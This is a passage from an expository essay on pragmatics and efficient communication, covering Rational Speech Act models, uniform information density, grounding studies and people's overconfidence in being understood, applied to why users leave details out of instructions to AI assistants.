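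The prior can outweigh the evidence from the speaker's choice of word. Suppose the two players are in the middle of a task that needs circles, so that the circle has a prior of 0.9 and the blue square 0.1. On hearing "blue", the listener multiplies 0.9 by 1/3 to get 0.3, and 0.1 by 1/2 to get 0.05. The circle's probability is then 0.3 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.86. This is only slightly below the 0.9 it would have kept if the listener had considered only the literal meaning.

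With a flat prior, L₀(s | u) is one divided by the number of things the utterance is true of. The speaker therefore avoids false utterances and prefers those that fit few other things and take little effort to produce. Scontras and colleagues identify these three preferences with Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner.

### Leaving out the usual

If the literal listener has a flat prior, it treats no possibility as more typical than another, so the model can't explain why people leave out what is typical. Some versions of the model therefore give the literal listener an informative prior as well.

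Suppose nine in ten of a user's restaurant bookings are for dinner and the rest are for lunch, and the assistant knows this. The user can say "Book a table" or add "for dinner" or "for lunch", and the penalty for the extra words is again ln 2, which halves the longer version's score. For a dinner, the short version scores 0.9 and the long one scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the user leaves the meal out 64 percent of the time (0.9 ÷ 1.4). For a lunch, the short version scores 0.1 and the long one still scores 0.5, so the user leaves the meal out 17 percent of the time (0.1 ÷ 0.6).

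The assistant can then learn something from the omission. The probability of dinner rises from 0.9 before the instruction to 0.97 after it, because this user would probably have mentioned lunch if they had meant it. Horn's two principles both suggest dinner in this example, the R principle because dinner is the usual meal and the Q principle because the user would have said so if they had meant the unusual one.

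The numbers are invented, and the modeler has to supply a good deal of the model. Nobody can measure α independently, and Scontras and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of alternative utterances is largely ad hoc. The game limits the speaker to four words, while a user could type almost anything to an AI.

*Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (White, Mu and Goodman, 2020) notes that comparing all possible utterances is impractical in all but the smallest settings, and suggests that speakers instead acquire habits that give the same results. The study trained a neural network to describe one of three color patches. Training rewarded descriptions that let a simulated listener find the right patch and penalized length, but the network never compared alternative descriptions. Other simulated listeners then picked the right patch 94 percent of the time from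 its descriptions, compared with 67 percent for a network that had learned to describe patches without seeing the other two. The first network also wrote longer descriptions when the three colors were similar. These results show that habits could produce informative descriptions, but not that people rely on them. If people do, a user may leave things out of an instruction without considering what the particular AI reading it can work out.

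### Do people play the game this way?

The predictions of Frank and Goodman's model correlated at 0.98 with the words chosen by people playing the speaker, and at 0.99 with the objects chosen by people playing the listener. But Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, noticed that only about 17 percent of the trials were like the one with the blue square, where thinking about the speaker narrows the choice to one object. In most of the others, either the word fitted only one object or no reasoning could have settled which object was meant. A listener who never thought about the speaker would have done just as well on those trials.

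Sikos and colleagues ran the game again online, with one trial per person. A typical display had a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. Most speakers chose the word that fit only the target object. 94 percent chose "mitt" over "blue" for the blue mitt, and 90 percent chose "green" over "boot" for the green boot.

Listeners made much less use of what the speaker could have said instead than they could have. On hearing "blue", they should favor the boot, because someone who meant the mitt would have said "mitt". They chose the boot 49, 64 and 61 percent of the time in three experiments. On hearing "boot", they should favor the blue boot for the same reason, but they chose it only 46, 45 and 37 percent of the time. The third experiment included a story about a bomb that the listener had to defuse. Across all conditions, the RSA model predicted listeners' choices no better than a model of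 a literal listener that also accounted for which objects caught people's attention.

The speakers' word choices show how much the listeners could have inferred but didn't. Speakers said "blue" 32 percent of the time when they meant the blue boot and 6 percent of the time when they meant the blue mitt. If speakers meant each object equally often, "blue" meant the boot about 84 percent of the time.

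One trial with an invented partner gives people little reason to think hard, and typical participants spent about 12 seconds on it. Listeners in a real conversation may well do better. The speakers' results matter more for the argument about instructions, because its second premise concerns what people say. But the listeners' results suggest that when speakers choose their words expecting the listener to draw an inference, the listener may not draw it.

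### Unusual instruments and the optional "that"

Games with colored objects test which word people choose, but a better test of omission is whether people mention something at all. In 1987 the psychologists Paula Brown and Gary Dell had people retell short stories in which someone used a tool, and found that speakers were more likely to mention the tool if it was unusual. Listeners who hear that a man stabbed someone will probably assume he used a knife, but they won't guess an icepick. Brown and Dell thought that speakers do this as a general habit, whoever is listening, and separately adjust for the particular person they are talking to.

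Grigoroglou and Papafragou (2016) tested the same idea in *Are children flexible speakers?* They showed 24 adults video clips of a man doing everyday things with either a typical instrument or an odd one, such as watering plants with a watering can or with a hat. The adults described each clip to a listener. They named the odd instruments 87 percent of the time and the typical ones 22 percent.

Some listeners watched the clips beside the speaker, while others sat behind a barrier. Adults left out the instrument more often when the listener could see it, but they still named it 47 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when the listener couldn't see it.

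In a second experiment, adults saw two pictures side by side, for example a woman sweeping with a broom and the same woman sweeping with a branch. They had to tell the listener what the woman in the circled picture was doing. This time only the instrument distinguished the pictures, and adults usually named it, whether it was odd (93 percent) or typical (88 percent). Whether they mentioned a typical detail therefore depended on whether the listener needed it.

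Children between four and six usually left out the typical instrument, even though the listener needed it. The older children named it only 19 percent of the time and the younger ones 8 percent. They named the odd instrument more often, as adults had in the first experiment. Children seem to start leaving out typical details before they start checking whether a particular listener needs them.

The *Uniform Information Density* (UID) hypothesis, which *Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices* reviews critically, holds that speakers try to spread information evenly over an utterance. A word or structure with probability p in context carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. Speakers can shorten or drop anything nearly certain because it carries almost no information. When something is surprising and so carries a lot, an extra word helps to spread that information out.

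T. Florian Jaeger tested this in 2010 on the English word "that", which is optional in sentences such as "I guess (that) we're late." Using recorded conversations, he compared several factors that might affect whether speakers include it. According to *Form and function*, the strongest factor was how much information the beginning of the following clause carried. Speakers were least likely to use "that" after "guess", which nearly always comes with such a clause, and most likely to use it after "worry", which rarely does. If, for example, a clause followed "guess" 90 percent of the time and "worry" 5 percent of the time, it would carry 0.15 bits of information after "guess" and 4.3 bits after "worry".

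Evidence also supports the hypothesis for the omission of case markers in Japanese, articles in German newspapers and subjects in Russian sentences, according to *The Role of UID for the Usage of Verb Phrase Ellipsis*. These findings support the premise that people leave out what others can predict. But a missing "that" doesn't leave the listener unsure what the speaker wants. The experiments on instruments are closer to an underspecified instruction, because the speakers left out a fact about the event.

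Predictability doesn't always lead people to say less. After a sentence like "John gave Bill the book," people tend to continue with something about Bill, since he now has the book. UID therefore predicts that speakers will more often call Bill "he" and more often repeat John's name. Kravtchenko (2022), in *Integrating Pragmatic Reasoning in an Efficiency-Based Theory of Utterance Choice*, a doctoral thesis at Saarland University, tested this in two experiments and found no such effect, regardless of the verb, the task, or whether "he" could have referred to either character.

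These experiments tested the choice between a pronoun and a fuller expression, so they don't contradict the findings about instruments. Saying "he" instead of "Bill" also saves hardly any effort. Kravtchenko acknowledges that an effect might appear in other languages or in livelier, more interactive tasks. UID's supporters present it as a principle for every level of language, but these results suggest it works less well for choices about referring to people and things than for small grammatical words.

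### Why people say more than they need

When people describe objects, they often break Grice's second maxim of quantity, which is to say no more than is needed. If a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin are on the table, "the small pin" is enough to identify the last one, but many people say "the small blue pin". *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which speakers added an unnecessary color word 79 percent of the time when size was enough, but an unnecessary size word only 7 percent of the time when color was enough. Some researchers concluded that speakers aren't economical at all.

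The basic RSA model can't explain the extra color word. The literal listener already picks the right pin with certainty after hearing "small", so "blue" adds no information. Even with no penalty for extra words, the model predicts that speakers will use the longer description only as often as the shorter one.

Degen and colleagues changed one assumption by letting a word fit an object more or less well, rather than treating it as simply true or false. People may disagree about whether a pin is small, but seldom about whether it is blue, so adding "blue" removes some of the doubt that "small" leaves. In the researchers' example, the literal listener picks the right pin with probability 0.48 after "small" and 0.50 after "small blue". The gain is tiny, but a speaker who cares strongly about being understood will still say "small blue" 79 percent of the time. Adding a size word to a color word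 brings no such gain, because the color word is already reliable.

They had picked the settings to reproduce the known figures, so the illustration alone is weak evidence for the model. To test the model, they had 58 pairs of people play a reference game over live chat, in which the speaker could type anything. Speakers again added color words much more readily than size words, and did so more often when the objects varied more in color. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the proportions in each condition, but five parameters were fitted to the same data, so the close match is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests.

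In their next experiment, 61 pairs identified food in normal and strange colors. Other participants had rated how typical each item was of its kind. A yellow banana scored 0.98 out of 1, a brown one 0.66 and a blue one 0.42. The less typical the color was, the more often speakers mentioned it. This pattern held even when the listener needed the color to tell two bananas apart. Speakers then always mentioned the color of a blue banana, but sometimes called a yellow one just "the banana". Presumably they trusted the listener to assume the normal color. Leaving out "yellow" here is a close laboratory counterpart of an underspecified instruction.

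Saving effort also seems to have played little part in either experiment. When Degen and colleagues estimated the penalty for adding a size or color word in the first experiment, it came out near zero, and their best model of the second had no penalty at all. People will apparently type one more word for a small gain in clarity. This doesn't show that they would type three more sentences, which some users would need to describe everything they want. But if an instruction lacks a short detail, the user more likely left it out because they didn't think it would help than to save effort.

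### The trouble with stating the obvious

Spelling everything out takes users more effort and may also mislead the reader, a drawback that UID doesn't predict. Kravtchenko and the linguist Vera Demberg had people read short texts such as "John went shopping. He paid at the till." The second sentence is redundant because everyone knows that shoppers pay. Readers assume that John normally pays if the sentence is left out, but when it was included they tended to conclude that he usually *doesn't*, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention it. The thesis reports three experiments with this result.

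Under uniform information density (UID), redundant words waste the speaker's effort but do no other harm. In the rational speech act (RSA) model, they can also change the message. A speaker is unlikely to mention something the listener would have assumed anyway, so the pragmatic listener looks for a situation in which it would be worth saying. If the speaker mentions that John paid, for example, the listener may infer that John often leaves without paying.

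Horn had noticed a similar effect with wording. "She stopped the car" suggests that she used the brake. The longer "She got the car to stop" makes listeners suspect that she did it some other way.

A redundant color word causes no such trouble, probably because the listener can easily see a reason for it, such as making the pin quicker to find. Redundant detail risks misleading the listener when the only apparent reason for it is that something is unusual. If a user writes "Book a table for four on Friday, somewhere with chairs", an assistant might reasonably wonder whether one of the guests has trouble standing. A user who lists every ordinary requirement also makes it harder for the assistant to tell which requirements are special.

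Kravtchenko argues that the RSA model explains more than UID for this reason, provided it treats communication as lossy, meaning that some of what the speaker says may not reach the listener. Speakers in this version of the model use shorter forms for predictable meanings, as UID predicts, because the listener can recover those meanings even when part of the message is lost. This version also explains why more noticeable redundant statements produced stronger inferences.

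### What listeners infer from silence

If listeners suspect something unusual when a speaker mentions the usual, they should also assume that all is normal when the speaker mentions nothing unusual. Rohde and Kurumada quote a description of a Himalayan temple that takes about four hours to reach on foot. Most readers assume that walking is the only way up and would feel misled if they later found a cable car, even though the statement about walking would still be true.

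Even a delay can be informative. The gap between turns in conversation is often 200 milliseconds or less, so if Bob says "I love you" and Sarah takes most of a second to reply, he may suspect before she speaks that she doesn't feel the same way.

The Avianca controllers drew this kind of inference before the crash, when the crew asked for priority but never said "emergency", the fixed expression (like "mayday") that pilots use to claim the right to land first. Levinson explains the controllers' reaction by an ordinary rule of language use. When words form a scale from weak to strong, listeners take a speaker who uses a weaker one to mean that the stronger one doesn't apply. Someone who says that a crucible is still warm suggests that it is no longer red hot. By the same rule, a crew that asks for priority without declaring an emergency suggests that it doesn't have one.

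Under the RSA model, the controllers had good reason to infer that the crew was not in danger. "Emergency" was a short word that everyone in the conversation knew, and a crew in danger had every motive to say it, so its absence should have been strong evidence. The inference failed because this crew, for whatever reason, did not speak as the controllers expected a crew in danger to speak.

The same calculation applies to the peanut allergy. Suppose one booking in ten includes a guest with a serious allergy, and users mention the allergy nine times out of ten. If the user doesn't mention an allergy, the probability that a guest has one falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If users mention allergies only half the time, it falls to about 5 percent. If they mention them one time in ten, because they think the assistant already knows, it falls only to 9 percent, and the assistant learns almost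 nothing from the omission. How much an assistant can conclude from an omission depends on how reliably its users would have mentioned the missing detail, which it can't determine from the instruction.

### Which omissions to expect

For the dinner booking, the theory predicts that users will leave out details typical of the request, such as dinner rather than lunch or a table indoors in January. They will also leave out what is obvious to both sides, such as the user's town, and what the conversation has made predictable. For example, a user who has just been discussing Thai restaurants with the assistant doesn't need to add "Thai". The evidence is strongest for typical details, where speakers dropped facts about what had happened as well as grammatical words. For predictable details, the evidence is good at the level of grammar, but Kravtchenko's results on pronouns are a reason not to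 generalize too far.

Most guests don't have an allergy, so an efficient user should mention this guest's, as speakers mention the icepick and the blue banana. The exception is when the user believes the assistant already knows about it. According to the theory, leaving out "dinner" works with almost any reader who knows about restaurants, but leaving out the allergy works only with a reader who knows this guest.

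These are only tendencies, since adults in the video experiment still named about a fifth of the typical instruments and left out about an eighth of the odd ones. Leaving out what is typical also works only if the speaker and listener agree on what is typical. A user who always eats at six and one who always eats at half past seven have equally little reason to mention the time, so an assistant that fills in the usual time for restaurants in general will get at least one of them wrong.

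## When speaker and listener do not share the context

The third premise of the central argument is that short messages work only if speaker and listener share the context. Friends share much of it before they speak, and strangers build some within minutes by talking. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call this process *grounding*. In one of their examples, Alan mentions "my dogs" to Barbara and means his feet. Even if she guesses this correctly, they both still have to come to believe that they agree about what he is referring to.

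### How descriptions get shorter

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, recorded eight pairs of Stanford students arranging matching sets of cards. Each student had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. A screen hid each student's cards from the other. One student, the director, had the cards in a particular order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put the matcher's cards in the same order. The pairs could talk as much as they liked and did the task six times, with a new order each time.

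Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended up calling it "the ice skater."

The shorter name works because the pair has already agreed on it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs divide the process of agreeing into a *presentation*, in which the director offers a description, and an *acceptance*, in which the matcher says "okay" or just lets the conversation go on. The matcher can also withhold acceptance until the director says more. When a director called one figure "the rabbit", the matcher said only "Uh", so the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. Matchers asked for more detail on 36 percent of the figures in the first round, 12 percent in the second and 3 percent in the last.

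One of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's results seems to count against an information-theoretic account, but it fits the entropy argument well enough if the context includes the names the pair has agreed on. Within a round, every card placed leaves fewer candidates for the next one, so descriptions should get shorter towards the end. In the first round they shortened by 4.6 words per position. By the sixth round the decline was only 0.4 words, although the number of remaining cards fell just as fast. As Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue, this contradicts a theory that considers only the cards on the table. But by then a name like "the ice skater" already picks out one figure from all 12, so having fewer cards left saves almost no words.

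The shortening depends on feedback. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe a 1964 study in which people shortened their descriptions only if the listener could speak in return. Galati and Brennan (2010) report that descriptions shorten much less when the listener is silent or imaginary, or when the speaker talks to a tape recorder. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs therefore reject what they call the literary model of reference, in which speakers talk as if they were writing to distant readers. A typed instruction is closer to that model than the conversations they studied, because the user finishes it before the assistant can react.

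### People who were not there

The psychologist Herbert Clark classified people by their role in a conversation. As *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) summarizes his scheme, an *addressee* is the person the speaker is talking to, and an *overhearer* has no right or responsibility to take part. Overhearers include eavesdroppers, who listen secretly or at a later time.

In 1989 Michael Schober and Clark compared addressees and overhearers who heard the same words in a matching task. The overhearers understood less, and those who started listening in the third round did worse than those who heard the whole game. Overhearers couldn't ask for more detail. The speaker and addressee also move on as soon as the addressee is satisfied, even if an overhearer still doesn't know which figure looks like an ice skater.

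Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, measured how much of such a conversation an outsider can follow. They took chat transcripts from earlier tangram games and asked people who hadn't played to pick the right figure out of 12. When 60 people read single descriptions out of context, they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent by chance. Descriptions from the last round were only slightly harder to match than those from the first. Accuracy depended more on the figure, since some figures looked much more like what the players called them than others did.

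These private names weren't arbitrary, since someone who has never met the players can often see why they would call a figure "the ice skater". In a further experiment, Boyce and colleagues picked ten games in which the players had developed unusually private names, and had 196 people each read through a whole game. Reading the descriptions in their original order, instead of shuffled, roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. Having played the game multiplied the odds by a further factor of about 4.4. Boyce and colleagues point out that the original players may also have tried harder, so taking part may not explain all of that advantage.

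### Is a new session like overhearing?

An assistant in a new session is an addressee, because the user is writing to it and it can reply. But it is an outsider to everything that happened earlier, including the user's conversations with other people and any sessions it has no record of. If the user pastes in a long email thread and types "Reply to this", the assistant is, in Clark's terms, an addressee only for those three words. It is a late eavesdropper on the thread, so it has to make sense of messages that other people wrote for each other.

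The experiment with private names suggests that the thread will help most if it is complete and in order. But Boyce and colleagues tested people, and an AI model may use a transcript differently. An assistant that works through a task unattended is also closer to an overhearer than one that replies after every step, because it asks questions less often, though it could.

According to Boyce and colleagues, several studies, including Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), found that people who have settled on short names with one partner go back to longer descriptions with a new one. If users did this at the start of every session, their instructions would be long but complete. But a new session has the same product name and screen as the last one, so a user might well treat the assistant as the same partner and type "the same place as last time" when it has no record of last time. The tangram studies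 can't show how often this happens, since their speakers always knew when they had a new partner.

### How much longer a message has to be

Premise 3 may be too strict, because two people never have exactly the same expectations and still manage with short messages. In 2011, Juba, Kalai, Khanna and Sudan worked out how much a difference in expectations lengthens messages.

Suppose the speaker's and listener's probabilities for any meaning differ by at most a factor of α. The two also share a dictionary that gives every meaning a random, endlessly long name, and the speaker may stop partway through a name. The listener then picks the meaning they find most probable among those whose names begin that way.

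The speaker doesn't know the listener's probabilities but can work out which other meanings might win. If the speaker gives the intended meaning a probability of p, the listener's probability for it could be as low as p/α. The listener's probability for a rival could be up to α times the speaker's. So a rival is dangerous only if the speaker gives it a probability of at least p/α². Probabilities add up to 1, which means there can be at most α²/p such rivals. Telling one meaning apart from that many takes about log₂(α²/p) bits, which equals log₂(1/p) + 2 log₂ α. Averaged over all meanings, the message length is therefore about

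H(M | C) + 2 log₂ α

plus a small constant. The first term is the length that would be enough if both had the same expectations. The second is the price of the difference.

A speaker can leave out most of what context supplies even if the listener's view of the context is somewhat different. Suppose a user has a million files, and context leaves only 3 bits of uncertainty about which one they mean. Without context, identifying the file would take 20 bits. With context, it takes about 5 bits if the assistant's expectations are within a factor of two of the user's, and about 10 bits if they are within a factor of ten.

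This depends on the speaker knowing roughly how large α is. A user who assumes a factor of two when the real one is a hundred will give too little detail. If the assistant assigns the intended meaning zero probability, α is infinite and the formula is no help.

In conversation, speakers don't need to know α because they can add words until the listener understands. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs quote a speaker who mentions "the Fords", gets no response, tries "Mrs. Holmes Ford", and finally adds "the cellist", which the listener recognizes. The speaker started with the shortest name and added words only when needed. Someone typing an instruction has to choose the length in advance.

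### What a speaker gains and risks

Real languages have no random dictionary, and Brochhagen's model in *Signaling Under Uncertainty* does not use one. The model builds on the Rational Speech Act framework and has two possible meanings and three messages. Each meaning has its own clear message, and a shorter third message fits both. In the restaurant example, the user might say "Book a table for dinner", "Book a table for lunch" or just "Book a table".

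In Brochhagen's simulations, the speaker gains 1 if the listener understands, but loses 0.4 for sending a clear message or 0.1 for sending the short one. A clear message is always understood, so it yields 0.6. The short one yields p − 0.1 on average, where p is the chance that the listener picks the intended meaning, so it is the better choice only if p is above 0.7.

The speaker has to estimate p, and a wrong estimate can lead to a much lower payoff. A user who estimates p at 0.9 expects a payoff of 0.8 from the short message. If p is really 0.4, the payoff is 0.3, half of what the clear message would have brought.

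In the model, a short message can work even when speaker and listener have different expectations. Someone who usually eats out at lunchtime can still say "Book a table" and get a dinner reservation, as long as they know the assistant will assume dinner. Premise 3 should therefore be that an efficient code works only if the speaker correctly predicts how the listener will interpret the words. Sharing the context is the most common way to achieve that.

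Brochhagen then simulated 10,000 pairs who started with random expectations and communicated 50 times. In their first exchange, speakers gained about 0.57 on average, less than the 0.6 they would have got by always being clear. They did better as both sides adjusted to each other and to which meanings came up. When one meaning came up 90 percent of the time, the average rose to 0.72 out of a possible 0.87. When both meanings were equally common, it reached only 0.61.

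Some pairs never reached the best arrangement because the speaker stopped using the short message after an early misunderstanding, and so learned nothing more about how the listener would interpret it. Speakers who assumed that the listener was also learning from the context avoided this problem. They reached the full 0.87 when one meaning predominated, but when neither did, they took too many risks and ended up at 0.58.

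When an assistant starts every session afresh, its users seem to be in a similar position to Brochhagen's speakers in their first exchange, where being explicit is better on average, but with two advantages and one disadvantage. Users and assistants don't start with random expectations, because both know that people usually book restaurants for dinner. Users also remember earlier sessions and can learn what the assistant tends to assume. However, Brochhagen's speakers find out immediately whether the listener understood, while a user may not discover that the assistant booked lunch until the confirmation arrives, or until they go to the restaurant on Friday.

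### Speakers think they are clearer than they are

If short messages depend on the speaker's estimate of the listener, the accuracy of that estimate matters. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly had speakers try to convey one meaning of an ambiguous sentence through tone of voice. One sentence was "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man might have the gun. The speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous but still overestimated how often listeners understood the intended meaning.

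A University of Chicago news report on the study, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, says that listeners misunderstood 39 percent of the time, and that when speakers thought they had got their meaning across, they were wrong in 46 percent of cases. Taken literally, those figures would mean that listeners did better on the sentences speakers thought had failed than on those they thought had succeeded. The figures make more sense if speakers believed they had been understood in 46 percent of the cases where listeners misunderstood, and doubted it in 12 percent of the cases where listeners understood. Speakers would then have thought they had succeeded about 72 percent of the time (0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88), when they had actually succeeded 61 percent of the time.

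Keysar thinks speakers overestimate how well they are understood because the mental effort of speaking makes it hard for them to notice how unclear they are. Another possible explanation is that people find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know. A speaker who means that Angela had the gun would then hear a pause that makes this clear, though listeners hear no such pause. But Keysar and Henly also played recordings to people who knew the intended meaning and hadn't said the sentences themselves, and these people didn't systematically overestimate how well the listeners had understood.

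### Listeners overestimate too

A careful listener could make up for an overconfident speaker. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022) tested whether listeners know when they have misunderstood. In the study, 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers sat back to back. One person said a phrase like "What have you been up to?" and tried to convey one of four meanings, such as suspicion that the listener had been unfaithful or annoyance that the listener was half an hour late. The listener had to choose among the four.

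Listeners chose correctly 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, but thought they were right 85 percent of the time. Speakers thought the listeners had understood 70 percent of the time. Americans who knew no Chinese heard the same recordings and were given an English version of each phrase and its meanings. They were right 35 percent of the time and thought they were right 65 percent of the time.

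Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, asked whether people judge their understanding more accurately when the language is close to their own. They played recordings in Spanish and in a Chinese dialect from Northern Jiangsu to Italian and Mandarin speakers who knew neither, and later played the Spanish recordings to native speakers. The first two rows below come from Lau and colleagues and the others from Ren and colleagues.

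| Listeners | Language they heard | Actually right | Believed they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers | Mandarin | 44% | 85% |
| English speakers | Mandarin | 35% | 65% |
| Spanish speakers | Spanish | 42% | 89% |
| Italian speakers | Spanish | 40% | 80% |
| Italian speakers | Northern Jiangsu dialect | 26% | 54% |
| Mandarin speakers | Northern Jiangsu dialect | 30% | 83% |
| Mandarin speakers | Spanish | 32% | 77% |

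People overestimated their understanding more when the language was closer to their own. Ren and colleagues attribute this to confidence, which rose with closeness. The Italian and Mandarin listeners saw a translation of each sentence before hearing it, so they knew what the words meant but not which of four things the speaker meant by them. A familiar-sounding language apparently made them too sure that they had understood the speaker's meaning.

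The experiments show that people are bad at noticing when leaving things out has caused a misunderstanding, but these percentages don't measure how often that happens in ordinary life. The experimenters assigned the meanings at random, which removed the clues from the situation that efficient speakers count on. Outside the laboratory, someone who turns up half an hour late and hears "What have you been up to?" can probably work out what it means.

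The overestimates may not be as large for ordinary requests either. Ren and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Guessing which of four meanings a speaker intends from tone of voice is hard. That difficulty could explain a good part of the overall gap, though not why the Italians overestimated more with Spanish, which was easier for them than the Chinese dialect. People may judge quite well whether an assistant has understood a request for a routine restaurant booking.

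### E-mail and old friends

Typed instructions have no tone of voice. Lau and colleagues describe a 2005 e-mail study by Kruger and colleagues in which people who wrote sarcastic messages could "hear" the sarcasm and thought it was obvious. Recipients also overestimated how well they understood the messages. Ren and colleagues add that people think they can detect sarcasm equally well in any medium, but they are worse at it when reading. Lau and colleagues say their own results apply directly to one-way messages such as e-mails, and only tentatively to conversation. An instruction to an assistant that then does the task on its own is closer to an e-mail.

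Knowing a speaker well doesn't necessarily help a listener understand them. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, tested 24 couples who had been married for an average of 14 years. Each speaker tried to convey a meaning with a phrase such as "It's getting hot in here", which might be a request to open the window. Speakers expected their spouses to understand better than strangers would, but the experiment found no clear difference, though it was too small to rule out a slight one. In a similar test with student couples, partners did slightly better than strangers, but by much less than the speakers expected.

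Listeners also made more mistakes with friends. In another experiment, a director asked for "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse that both people could see. The listener could also see a toy mouse, which a panel hid from the director. Listeners looked at the toy about equally often whether the director was a friend or a stranger, but they moved it on 24 percent of trials with a friend and 15 percent with a stranger. Savitsky and colleagues think that people are less careful with friends because they assume that a friend sees things as they do.

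Psychologists still disagree about how strongly such self-centered readings affect comprehension. Early experiments suggested that listeners start from their own point of view and use common ground only to correct themselves, but later experiments called this into question (described in Barr et al., 2025, *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*).

Savitsky and colleagues don't claim that closeness makes communication worse in general. A chef and a sous-chef may understand each other very well about food, and misunderstand each other only when they assume the same is true of everything else. Similarly, a user whose assistant has learned how they like their reports written may start to expect the same understanding when they ask for help with a dinner with friends, about which the assistant has no information.

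### Why conversations survive

A defender of premise 2 can reply that none of this makes people inefficient, because speakers should risk a misunderstanding if it takes only a few words to clear up. In the tangram task, more than a third of the first-round descriptions weren't enough for the matcher, but the pairs misplaced only 2 percent of the figures across all six rounds. The whole session, including the matchers' questions and the directors' answers, took about 25 minutes.

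Suppose adding a detail takes effort L, clearing up a misunderstanding takes effort R, and leaving the detail out causes a misunderstanding with probability q. The speaker should leave it out as long as q × R is less than L. For example, if the detail takes six words and clearing up a misunderstanding takes twelve, leaving the detail out saves words on average as long as it causes a misunderstanding less than half the time.

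Repair can take much more effort when the listener acts before anyone notices the problem. If the assistant books a table in the wrong town, the user has to cancel it and find another one for Friday evening. If that is as much trouble as typing 300 words, leaving out the six words is worthwhile only if the chance of a wrong booking is below 2 percent. So even a user with an accurate idea of what the assistant knows can leave out too much by following habits that work in conversation. An assistant can reduce the effort of repair by asking before it acts, much as the matchers did.

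Repair also requires someone to notice a problem. In the Mandarin experiment, speaker and listener both believed they had succeeded on 61 percent of the phrases, but they were wrong about 48 percent of those. So about 29 percent of all phrases were misunderstood without either person noticing. Discussion, which the procedure did not allow, would probably have exposed some of these failures. But Lau and colleagues point out that studies of repair rarely check whether people end up with the right meaning, so nobody knows how many misunderstandings repair leaves in place.

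Chang and colleagues (2010) studied hospital shift changes in which the doctors could talk freely. For 60 percent of the patients, the incoming intern misidentified what the departing intern considered the most important information. The interns nonetheless thought the handoffs had gone well.

Even an explicit confirmation can mislead. Lau and colleagues describe a traveler named Y. Bassok who gave a travel agent his first initial. She heard "Why?" and replied that she needed his name for the reservation. He explained that Y was his initial and spelled out his surname, "B.A.S.S.O.K." The agent said OK, but she had apparently heard the last two letters as "OK" too, and she sent him a ticket for Y. Bass.

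### Efficient and mistaken omissions

An omission is *efficient* if the listener can fill in what is missing, and *mistaken* if the speaker wrongly believes the listener can. Leaving the peanut allergy out of a request to book dinner is efficient if the assistant has a record of it. Otherwise the omission is mistaken, even though the request is worded the same way and the user may be just as confident.

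Efficient-communication theory by itself predicts only efficient omissions. Predicting mistaken omissions also requires the finding that speakers overestimate how well listeners will understand them. The evidence for this overestimation is fairly consistent, but most of it comes from artificial tasks with deliberately ambiguous phrases. The speakers who said just "bat" when the listener could see both an animal and a baseball bat are a more natural example, since nobody had asked them to be ambiguous.

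The distinction matters because better interpretation helps only with efficient omissions, where the assistant already has the missing information. When an omission is mistaken, the information has to come from somewhere else. The assistant can't always tell which kind it is dealing with, and users are unlikely to warn it, since nothing seems to them to be missing. Mistaken omissions are most likely to involve facts that a user has often discussed with other people, such as a close friend's allergy. The user is so used to everyone knowing these facts that they easily forget the assistant was never told.

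## How much of the intent an instruction to AI leaves out

The same omission can be efficient with one reader and mistaken with another, so anyone who asks how much an instruction leaves out has to say who is reading it. In the identity that Cheng and Cotterell use, the uncertainty that the words (U) leave about the meaning (M) is what remains even with the full context (C), plus what only context can settle:

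H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

In the office example, "Decline" leaves 4 bits of uncertainty for a reader who has no idea which of the 16 items is on the screen, and none for a reader who can see the screen.

Most assistants are somewhere between these two readers. Suppose the assistant can't see the screen but knows that the worker is going through the four items that arrived this morning. "Decline" now leaves four possible intents, or 2 bits, and a guess is right one time in four. If C′ stands for the part of the context that the assistant has, the last term of the identity splits in two:

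I(M; C | U) = I(M; C′ | U) + I(M; C | U, C′)

Here the assistant can fill in 2 of the 4 bits from what it knows, but it lacks the other 2. The fourth premise of the central argument, that assistants often lack context the user relies on, concerns only the 2 it lacks.

Calculating these quantities for a real instruction requires the probability of every possible intent, which nobody has. Researchers have instead tested the mathematics in settings where they know the intended meaning, and looked for signs of missing information in real requests.

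### A ceiling for readers who have only the words

Cheng and Cotterell use a standard result, Fano's inequality, to limit how often a reader with only the words can be right. Suppose the reader makes a guess, and someone then clears up whatever uncertainty remains. They first have to say whether the guess was right. If it is right with probability p, this takes H₂(p) bits on average, the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. If the guess was wrong, they also have to say which other meaning was intended. With N possible meanings, that takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Together, the two answers must cover all the uncertainty that the words left:

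H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(N − 1)

The more the words leave open, the lower this ceiling on p, however capable the reader is.

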